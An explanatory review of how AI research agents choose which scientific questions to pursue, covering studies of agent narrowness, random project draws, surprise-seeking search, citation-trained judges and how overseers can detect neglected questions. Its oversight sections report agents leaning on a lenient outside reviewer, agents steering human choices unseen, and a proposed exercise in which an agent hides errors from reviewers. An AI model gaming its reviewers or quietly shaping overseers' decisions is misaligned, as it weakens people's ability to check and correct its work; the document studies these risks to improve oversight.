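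The agents still had to decide what to do within a topic. Continual learning, which aims to let a model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, was the largest line of research. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on it with 166 papers from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or way of framing the problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves. Only 11% offered a fix that beat the best existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers.

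The conference papers had an advantage, because reviewers tend to accept papers with new methods and better results. A second comparison used 202 human preprints from the same months, which hadn't gone through that selection. On a ten-point scale, two Gemini models scored the preprints only 0.39 points higher than the agents' studies for novelty, and about 2 points lower for rigour. The size of the novelty gap therefore depends heavily on which human papers the agents' studies are compared with, and perhaps on the judges.

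Less novel work can still be valuable. A study that finds a flaw in a popular method can save other laboratories months of work, even if it introduces nothing new. Whether the agents' diagnoses were useful in this way depends on how many people rely on the methods they examined, which neither comparison measured.

Only 22.6% of the agents' studies reported support for their main hypothesis, although Evans's findings suggested that models may favour positive results. After negative results began to earn the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Perhaps agents pick up a preference for positive results from training text but drop it when the rewards change. However, in 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, agents wrongly treated this as proof that there was no effect, which could lead other agents to abandon a question too early.

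In controlled trials within the project, agents that saw each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Human scientists also follow each other, but copying the leader is an obvious way to raise a score, so the agents need not have learned it from people. In Zhong and colleagues' test, agents that could read earlier proposals covered more tasks than agents that had only an assigned topic. The agents that read proposals saw their peers' ideas but not a ranking of results, which may be why they spread out.

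Agents can make good use of freedom when people set the goal and a program can check the results. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, Wesley (2026) describes agents that chose their own approaches to known mathematical problems without a central coordinator. They worked on 12 construction problems and two further case studies and found new results on five problems. For example, they found new ways to arrange 604 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one. The agents also proved theorems that explain why some of their constructions work. This is good evidence that agents can choose promising approaches, but people had already decided which problems were worth solving.

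### Scientists who use AI

A much larger body of evidence concerns people who use AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Bisht and colleagues use its analysis to argue that AI narrows science.

Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI. They then drew samples of papers with and without AI, turned them into embeddings, and measured how wide a region each sample covered. The typical region was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI, and it was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. This means that papers using AI are more alike than other papers. Only 0.75% of all the papers used AI, so the 4.63% figure doesn't apply to the range of topics in science as a whole.

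Most of these papers used older methods, such as programs that sort data into categories or recognise images. These programs have no preferences about research questions, so they can't have passed on a human taste learned from text. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, impact or funding. Data availability seemed to matter much more. If agents also concentrate on subjects with plenty of data, the same practical reason could explain it.

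Career incentives may strengthen this narrowing. Scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't, although more successful scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth (2026) argues that competition for grants and jobs already pushes scientists toward safe projects, and that AI lets them produce more of the same work faster. On this view, the narrowing comes from how institutions reward people, and would continue even if the tools were unbiased.

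Newer data also suggest a narrowing, but the cause is less clear. Evans reports an analysis of 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, in which claims of no effect fell sharply and the range of ideas shrank after ChatGPT's release. Language models may have contributed, but the timing alone can't rule out other changes in the same years.

AI can also push research in the opposite direction. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicted the shapes of many proteins whose structures nobody had determined. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these proteins then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins with known structures. This supports the idea that biologists had neglected some proteins partly because they were hard to study, not because they were uninteresting. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug development, so it is too soon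 to tell whether the extra research will help patients.

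## Ways to correct an agent's choice of questions

Agents can waste effort by all choosing the same good question or by misjudging which questions are good. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other, and some remedies are designed to teach agents to copy human taste.

### Drawing a project at random

Averroes Labs tried to reduce crowding by letting chance decide between projects that agents already considered worthwhile. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports that when 120 agents chose their own AI safety projects, their choices overlapped as much as if they had been spread evenly across about 60 projects. When a weighted random draw made the choice instead, the equivalent number rose to about 890.

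The figure of 890 describes how rarely the agents' choices overlapped, since 120 agents can't spread over 890 projects. The 120 agents form 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs. If each agent picked independently from 60 equally likely projects, about 7,140 / 60 = 119 pairs would choose the same project. With 890 projects, only about 8 would.

The draw works as follows:

1. The agent divides its field into 5 to 10 options and lists two or three example projects under each.
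2. It gives each option a weight for how much promising work it contains, judging by the examples and not by how important the area sounds.
3. It draws one option with a real random number generator, such as a one-line Python command.
4. It divides that option into narrower ones and repeats the process until it has drawn a single question that it could start to test with one experiment.

Repeating the draw at three levels, with eight equally weighted options at each, means an agent could end up with any of 512 projects. The draw also seems essential, because when agents listed options and then took their favourite, their choices weren't clearly more spread out than those of agents with no help.

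Models are bad at choosing randomly without a tool. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* (2026), forty copies of one Claude model each named a number from 1 to 100, and all chose 37. When told to pick a number that few others would, 18 chose 60 because they had all calculated it from the same session identifier. Copies that knew the identifier was shared avoided the obvious choices but clustered at 58 and 86 instead. This may be why Averroes Labs tells agents not to give an option less weight for seeming crowded. If every agent avoids the same popular option, they may all move to the same alternative.

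The disadvantage of the draw is that agents sometimes take projects they think are worse. Averroes Labs couldn't measure this loss, but a simple example shows how it depends on the number of agents. Suppose two agents can each work on a project worth 10 or a project worth 8, and a second copy of the same project adds nothing. If both take the better project, they produce 10. If each tosses a coin, they produce 18 half the time, 10 a quarter of the time and 8 a quarter of the time, for an average of 13.5. But an agent working alone would average 9 with the coin, so it should take the better project.

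If the weaker project is worth 3, two agents that each choose by coin toss average 9.75, slightly less than the 10 they would get if both took the better project. If they instead choose each project with probability proportional to its value, the average rises to about 10.7. The example may overstate the benefit of spreading out, since a second team on the same project can catch the first team's mistakes.

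The draw can reduce bias as well as crowding. Suppose an interesting option and a dull one are equally promising, but an agent gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If it always takes its favourite, it spends all its effort on the interesting option. If it draws at random using those weights, it spends 60% there on average, which is much closer to the right 50%. The draw can't correct the remaining error in the weights or select an option the agent never listed.

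A shared list of claimed projects might reduce duplication with less loss, because agents could take the best project still available. In the IdeaTaste comparison, seeing earlier proposals helped agents cover more tasks, but telling them how common each direction was barely helped.

Agents also have to find the advice and follow it. Averroes Labs put a link to a letter describing the method in the search results of about 5,300 agents and tested about 50 versions. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used the draw from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. But OpenAI agents doing a literature review never opened the letter in 221 attempts. Putting the method in an agent's instructions would avoid this problem.

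### Asking for more varied ideas

A single agent can also try the same idea repeatedly. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied this with MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Across 11,000 runs, agents that planned to use a wider range of model types tended to win more medals. This could mean that better agents also have more varied ideas, so the researchers ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions.

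The agents used DeepSeek's R1 in two frameworks, with ten runs per competition. The normal instructions asked for different ideas at different levels of complexity, and the altered instructions asked for similar ideas. The altered instructions raised the share of competitions in which the first five ideas used at most two types of model from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one framework and 8.4 in the other.

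About half of that fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. Agents with the altered instructions kept trying to use the T5 model and ran out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had also tried another approach.

Variety therefore helped at least partly by making it more likely that at least one approach would work. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of getting any given approach to work. If it tries one approach five times, and an obstacle that stops one attempt would stop them all, its chance of success stays at 60%. If it tries five approaches with unrelated obstacles, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. This benefit should shrink as agents get better at programming.

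The experiment shows that reducing variety did harm, but it doesn't show that agents would gain from more variety than they normally have. It is also weak evidence about how agents choose research questions, since Kaggle had already set the problems and the scoring. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that varied proposals don't show that an agent is seeking information about the world. An agent could propose many different projects and still rank the useful ones last.

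### Searching for surprising results

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and its partners, gives an agent a dataset but no research question. It looks for hypotheses whose tests change a language model's beliefs. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe how it works:

1. The agent plans an experiment on the data and writes a hypothesis that predicts the result.
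2. The system asks a language model many times whether the hypothesis is true. With GPT-4o, it asked 30 times.
3. The agent writes and runs code to test the hypothesis.
4. The system shows the model the results and asks the same question again, just as many times.

The system turns the answers into two probability distributions for *θ*, the model's belief that the data support the hypothesis. Bayesian surprise is the distance between them:

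$$\text{surprise}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\theta\mid\text{results})\,\|\,P(\theta)\big)$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For an ideal reasoner, the average surprise over all possible results equals the expected information gain. So AutoDiscovery searches for information, whether or not it would improve a decision.

A hypothesis counts as a discovery only if the model's average belief crosses 50% after the test. The system calculates this belief by pooling the model's answers from before and after the test and adding one extra "true" and one extra "false". Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the test, which gives a starting belief of 25/32, or 78%. If it answers "true" 3 times out of 30 after seeing the results, the combined belief is 28/62, or 45%, and the hypothesis counts. If it answers "true"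 9 times, the combined belief is 34/62, or 55%, and the hypothesis doesn't count.

AutoDiscovery chooses what to test next by building a tree in which each hypothesis leads to follow-up hypotheses. It returns more often to branches that have produced many surprises, but gives a bonus to branches it has rarely tried. Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses tested on each, this method found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods.

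Agarwal and colleagues also compared Bayesian surprise with asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The table gives average human ratings, from 0 to 1, of the hypotheses each search found.

| What the search rewarded | Surprise | Interest | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The model calling it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
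| The model calling it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The model calling it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Results that surprised the model usually surprised people too, so its surprise doesn't just reflect gaps in its knowledge. But searching for surprise didn't produce hypotheses that people found more useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. Alternatively, the ratings may have been too rough to show a difference. The raters had advanced degrees in science or related subjects but weren't always familiar with the data, and they typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

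The rule for counting surprises could strengthen a human bias. It doesn't count results that confirm what the model already rated likely, even if the confirmation would let someone act. For example, if a model's "true" answers about a cheap drug rise from 17 to 29 out of 30, the system counts no surprise, though a hospital might now start using the drug. Ignoring such results resembles the taste for overturned assumptions that Davis described.

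However, the rule may also correct another bias. Evans found that models don't propose null hypotheses on their own. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were hypotheses that the model believed until the data failed to support them, so rewarding failed predictions could lead models to more findings of no effect.

A surprising result can also be wrong. If an agent tested 500 false hypotheses with a 5% chance of a false positive each time, about 25 would appear to be true, and those would be among its most surprising results. An agent rewarded for prediction errors can also get stuck on pure noise, which Amayuelas and colleagues call the noisy TV problem. The usual solution is to reward learning progress instead. But progress can be hard to estimate, which is why rewarding prediction errors worked better in WorldLLM, a system they describe.

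AutoDiscovery can also count nearly the same finding as surprising twice, because it measures the model's starting belief without showing it earlier discoveries. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, gave the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before measuring its belief. This removed 53.5% of the original surprises but added new ones equal to 16% of that number, for a net fall of 37.5%. Experts in neuroscience and social science judged earlier findings informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in one field and 8 of 32 in the other.

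Simply rewarding the system for the corrected surprises made no difference to how many it found, but changing how it picked the next hypothesis helped. The new version skipped hypotheses if earlier findings had already shifted the model's belief substantially, and favoured those least like earlier ones. It found 30.62% more corrected surprises on average. This makes the search less repetitive, but the measure of success is still the model's surprise.

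Evidence from real use is encouraging but limited, since one success doesn't show how many leads failed. Ai2 (2026) reports that AutoDiscovery found an unexpected signal in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a heavily studied collection of cancer data, and that researchers at the healthcare organisation Providence later confirmed it.

Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (2026) reports more mixed results from ten student projects at the University of Washington. One group found signs that routine tests of a battery's health might wear it out. If a controlled experiment confirmed this, laboratories could change how often they test. Another group used 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor designs. About half of the resulting hypotheses were illogical and none were worth pursuing, while real reactor measurements produced about 15 possible leads. In both cases,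 people had to work out which surprising results mattered.

### Copying human interest

Some developers treat inherited human judgement as a solution. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argued that nobody had found a good formula for what is interesting, and that agents exploit the formulas people write. For example, an agent rewarded for novelty may produce endless trivial variations. The paper proposed using language models to judge what is interesting instead, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting or boring.

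*OMNI* used GPT-3 to choose practice tasks for a separate agent learning to play Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The task set included 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, 90 boring variations such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that were too hard. The system gave more weight to tasks on which the agent's performance was changing, then multiplied the weight of any boring task by 0.001. If all 105 learnable tasks started with equal weights, the boring ones would together get about 0.6% of the practice.

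| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

The agent also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it rarely practised them, so interest was a good guide to useful practice here. But the boring tasks were mostly repetitions, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of two, and the researchers gave GPT-3 examples of how to choose. Recognising which medical question matters is far harder than recognising this kind of repetition. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extended the method by having a model compare each new task with similar ones in an archive and judge whether it was novel, surprising or worthwhile. This should reduce repetition, but it still relies on the model's judgement of what is interesting.

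A model trained on citations learns to copy what researchers collectively focused on. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect to receive, so their tests can't show whether citations are a good measure of value. After training, their larger Scientific Judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of pairs, up from 69.7%. On pairs of papers from 2025, which postdate its training data, training raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1%.

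GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, so strong models can already predict citations well. Using those predictions to reward new ideas is riskier, because agents may learn to propose more work on topics that already get too much attention. Pairing papers from the same field and year keeps the judge from favoring large fields, but not from favoring fashionable topics within a field. Many agents trained with the same judge would also probably propose similar ideas.

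Citations have an advantage over ratings of interest because researchers often cite a paper when they have used its method or result, which is some evidence that the paper was useful. Citations are most likely to help an agent whose current choices are worse than the average researcher's. They can't help much with valuable questions that researchers neglect.

### Estimating what an answer is worth

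If an agent misjudges how valuable a question is, the most direct remedy is to estimate the value of the information an answer would provide. Suppose a hospital spends $2 million a year on a treatment that has a 20% chance of doing nothing, and a $100,000 study would settle whether it works. If the hospital would otherwise continue the treatment, the study is worth 0.2 × $2 million − $100,000 = $300,000 in the first year.

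The table compares this study with two other invented ones that cost the same.

| Question | Chance of overturning the model's belief | Expected citations | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hospital's treatment work? | 20% | 5 | $300,000 |
| Does a famous gene affect another disease? | 30% | 60 | $50,000 |
| Does a rare fish change colour in winter? | 50% | 15 | −$100,000 |

An agent searching for surprise would favour the fish question, while one trained on citations would favour the gene question. Only an agent that estimated the value of answering each question would choose the treatment question, even though the study will probably confirm that the treatment works. The estimate for the fish question assumes that no decision depends on the answer, and that assumption may be wrong.

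The estimates are only as accurate as the probabilities and payoffs the agent uses. If the agent thought there was only a 4% chance that the treatment did nothing, the study would seem to lose $20,000. An agent could also exaggerate a question's payoff because the question resembles others that people write about enthusiastically. But a person can check a stated probability or payoff more easily than a score for how interesting a question is.

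Some evidence suggests that models' stated beliefs are informative. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that these beliefs were fairly consistent with the experiments the models went on to choose. The models' prior knowledge helped on average but was unreliable. Their beliefs changed most after the first results, which seem to have replaced much of what they believed before. If those results were unusual, a model could misjudge the value of the next experiment.

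The study also used a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A rational agent shouldn't be able to predict which way its own beliefs will move. If an agent is 80% sure of something, its average belief after a fair test should still be 80%. When high beliefs predictably fall and low ones rise, the agent is overreacting to new data. Overreaction would also inflate the Bayesian surprise that AutoDiscovery rewards.

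Explicit calculation helped weaker models play Battleship, and listing the possible rules corrected the bias toward OR rules in the blicket test. But for most research questions, the agent would have to invent the options and payoffs. It could name a decision that nobody is facing, as Fujimura's agent did.

Copies of an agent that all rank the hospital study first may all propose it, so estimating value doesn't prevent crowding. The copies could instead choose questions at random, with a higher chance of picking those they estimate to be more valuable. They could also reserve a fixed share of effort for basic questions like the one about the fish, whose value nobody can estimate yet, though someone would have to choose that share by judgement.

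## Overseeing agents that choose their own questions

People who oversee research agents could correct a biased choice of questions, but they may not notice it. Reviewers usually check the work an agent did, and that work can be flawless even when another question deserved the effort more.

### Why reviewers miss neglected questions

Reviewers can find a wrong calculation in an agent's work, but to notice a neglected question they have to think of it themselves and then judge that it was worth more than the one the agent chose. Competent work may discourage them from looking for one. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, the astrophysicist Risa Wechsler said the submissions she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", and warned that technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment".

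The problem gets worse when agents produce a lot of work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents a scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field, and told them to keep making useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced so much that the two researchers expected a full review to take months. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and agents verified results by proof or computation where possible. These checks can catch a false theorem, but they don't compare the theorems the agents chose with those that no agent tried to prove.

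Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) count steering a body of research among the hardest tasks to supervise in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, because there is no clear standard for judging it and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. They also argue that training on human approval leaves agents with the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice.

Reviewers may also share an agent's preferences. Suppose that an agent and a reviewer each neglect a certain kind of question, such as surveys of patients, 30% of the time. If *p* is that rate and *ρ* is the correlation between them, then

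$$P(\text{both neglect it})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

| Correlation | Both neglect it | Reviewer catches the agent's neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 (their neglect coincides) | 30% | 0% |

Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because reviewers share the same blind spots half the time, so that they all miss the question or all catch it, and judge independently the other half. Ten reviewers would then all miss the question about 15% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the original pair. Adding one reviewer with unrelated blind spots to that pair would cut the rate to about 6%. All these figures assume that reviewers look for missing questions, and a reviewer who reads only the finished paper may catch none.

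AI reviewers probably share many blind spots. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, wrong answers chosen at random would match 33% of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and choosing models from different companies didn't remove it. The study used test questions, though, so it doesn't measure how often models neglect the same research questions.

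Human reviewers may miss biases that an agent inherited from people. If the agent learned to neglect a kind of question, a reviewer probably neglects it too. People should find it easier to notice a preference they don't share, such as the preference of Fujimura's agent for questions about compression and storage. But Bowkis and colleagues expect some unfamiliar mistakes to be harder for people to recognise.

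### Research with a score to raise

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and AI developers hope that agents will do much of it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved.
- In "normal science", they judge experiments and interpretations, with help from further experiments and mathematics.
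- In "conceptual research", such as philosophy, they mostly have to think and argue, because no test can settle the matter before they need to judge the work.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating work that people can check with experiments or formal methods than about automating conceptual work, which they can't check that way. Choosing a question is often conceptual work, even when answering it isn't. For example, an experiment to test whether a training method reduces lying can't show beforehand that lying is the most important problem to work on.

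In 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers worked on problems with a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

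$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{method's score}-\text{weak model's score}}{\text{score with correct labels}-\text{weak model's score}}$$

If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model scored 80% when trained on correct labels, a method that reached 70% would have a PGR of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

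People chose the problem, the data, the models and the score. They also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore, which helped a lot. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress.

The second project covered ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the problems and the tests, then had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods and tried them on small models. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

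Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

Human direction didn't help this time. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents different human ideas made no difference either. The contrast with the first project could come from the newer model, the survey of earlier research that the agents shared, or the problems themselves. Neither project's results show which explanation is right.

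When they could choose, the agents mostly followed the best-known literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as an earlier paper had done. On power seeking, 95% used the same broad family of training methods. This looks like the human habit of returning to famous work, but the agents switched methods on two other problems when an alternative scored better.

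Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that an LLM judge rated as novel. On both problems they tested this way, the winning method scored at least as well as before. In a separate audit, where one model tested another in conversation, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. This is weak evidence, from a single extra run, that the agents had been neglecting a good approach to power seeking.

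The same project shows a problem that is easier to see across many results than in one. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. The winning methods for all ten problems still lowered scores on following instructions, by as much as 12 points, but each method passed because its drop was small enough to be noise. Chance alone would rarely lower all ten scores, although the tests weren't fully independent. A biased choice of questions can escape notice in the same way, because each question may be defensible even when the collection is lopsided.

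Neither project tested whether agents would have chosen the right problems. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to improve. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and that automating the scored work could give them more time to do so. Automation could also draw more money toward problems that already have a score, because progress on them would be cheaper and easier to see.

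### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended work with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and had researchers who wrote those papers review the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives unexpected data. Kirgis and colleagues allowed six days and $3,000 for model use on each question, plus computing time for experiments.

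The reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents had run hundreds of experiments with little help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. The agents struggled most with deciding which ideas deserved more work. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial datasets, dropped it too soon and ended up with a weaker one. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

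AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the experts later raised. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool. A reviewer without the agent's blind spots may therefore achieve little if the agent decides how to respond.

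AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but newer models may do better. The researchers acknowledge that their known views on AI progress could have influenced the study. The coauthors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became stuck on early conclusions.

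It isn't clear that the agents inherited these failures from humans, because nobody gave people the same six days to see whether they would drop good ideas as quickly. The result fits Carlsmith's view that people can evaluate normal science fairly well, since the experts easily recognised the papers as poor.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system called Station, in which a supervising agent keeps other agents on their approved directions for at least 60 time steps. The supervisor's instructions forbid it to propose questions or recommend topics. The 60-step minimum might have stopped the agents in the shadow evaluation from giving up early, but it would also keep an agent working on a poor question.

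### Whether people should keep the choice

Many scientists want to keep some control over what agents do. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reports interviews with 17 scientists about what they would need to trust agents. They wanted to check the work, protect private data, recognise bias, see how an agent reached its answer, and know who was responsible for it. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which research tasks agents take on.

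The scientists disagreed about which research tasks to give AI. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist wouldn't let AI suggest research ideas, but an anthropologist could imagine handing over the routine parts of writing up methods and results. Ai2 called the study exploratory, and the participants came from an existing network, so their views may not be typical.

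Accountability is one reason to reserve the choice of question for people. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that nobody can hold an agent morally responsible for its contributions, so the scientists who use it must oversee it and answer for the research. *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* argues instead that what people choose to study reflects human values and needs, and that discovery has no worth without human judgement. People may also know things that the agent can't find. A pharmacist might know that a hospital will soon stop using a drug, which would make a study of its best dose pointless.

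These are good reasons for people to decide what counts as valuable and to be able to stop a project, but they don't show that people choose better questions. Human biologists chose to concentrate on famous genes, and the scientists in Evans's survey favoured ideas that resembled their own.

Human approval could even introduce a bias that the agent lacks. Suppose an agent proposes equal numbers of interesting and dull questions that are all equally valuable, and people approve 60% of the interesting ones and 40% of the dull ones. Interesting questions then make up 60% of the approved projects. If 60% of the agent's proposals were interesting to begin with, the share after approval would be

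$$\frac{0.6\times0.6}{0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4}\approx 69\%$$

Even when a person formally makes the final choice, it can be hard to see how much an agent influenced it. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that people made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope during the development of the AI system of the same name. Over four weeks, however, the typical number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. The paper warns that people could become reviewers who can only say "yes". The 93.4% figure also doesn't show who thought of the options. If an agent lists five questions and leaves out the best one, a person who picks from the list makes the final choice without being able to pick the best question.

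Scientists already get some of their research ideas from AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 scientists. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. An agent's preferences could therefore affect research even if people write every final question.

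Choosing well may also get harder as ideas become easier to generate. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, and respondents reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If people had to approve every question, they might approve familiar ones quickly and leave the rest waiting. It might work better for people to set the goals and define what makes a question valuable, let agents propose and rank questions, and keep the power to overrule the agents. To use that power well, people need to see which questions the agents left out.

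### Checks that could reveal neglect

The simplest check is to have the agent record the questions it considered and why it rejected each one. Chen and colleagues did part of this. Each agent ranked a few possible methods and, before testing its favourite, wrote a short paper about it, which the system then locked. This stops an agent from inventing a reason after seeing the result, but the paper described only the chosen method. A record also can't include questions the agent never considered. Agents that ignored planted solutions usually didn't mention them in their reasoning, so even a complete log may not reveal what an agent overlooked.

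Agents can also state how valuable they expect each answer to be, including who would act differently and how likely that is. Reviewers can then dispute specific estimates and, if these are fixed in advance, later compare them with what happened. Agreeing on the estimates may be difficult, since the safety researchers in the TASTE study barely agreed with each other before discussing proposals. Researchers have tested how well models predict experimental results, but apparently not whether such estimates help overseers catch a poor choice of question.

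The evidence for using reviewers with different training is more indirect. The correlated mistakes that Gradient Institute describes suggest that a different company's model isn't different enough. The institute recommends combining human review, fixed rules and models with meaningfully different training. For choosing questions, a useful human reviewer might be someone who would use the answer, such as a nurse or an engineer, because another scientist in the field may share the field's habits. Someone other than the agent should also settle disagreements, because the agents in the shadow evaluation favoured the lenient reviewer.

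An audit looks for neglected topics across many projects. Wen and colleagues sorted their agents' ideas into eleven families and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them, which revealed the crowding. Chen and colleagues used a similar measure but found no link between variety and performance, so a narrow set of ideas isn't proof of bad choices. To check whether an agent is neglecting valuable topics, an audit needs a list of such topics that doesn't come from the agent or from counts of published papers. A medical audit could compare an agent's questions with the illnesses that cause the most harm, then check whether research could realistically answer a question about a neglected illness.

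Ai2 has proposed tests of whether an agent reviewing the literature misses contradictory evidence, but hasn't developed them yet. Such tests could catch an agent that avoids unwelcome answers, but they wouldn't show whether it chose the right subject to review.

Overseers could also fund research on a random sample of the questions an agent rejects and compare its value with that of the research the agent chose. If 30% of the chosen questions and 28% of the rejected ones led someone to make a better decision, the agent's ranking would be adding little. Measuring such a small difference would take thousands of projects, so this check suits cheap computational research better than clinical trials. It also can't cover questions that nobody listed.

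Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could help compare these checks. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research, and another team tries to find them. Researchers could adapt this by telling an agent to avoid one valuable kind of question, such as whether a common treatment does nothing. They could then measure how often reviewers notice the gap with and without each check.
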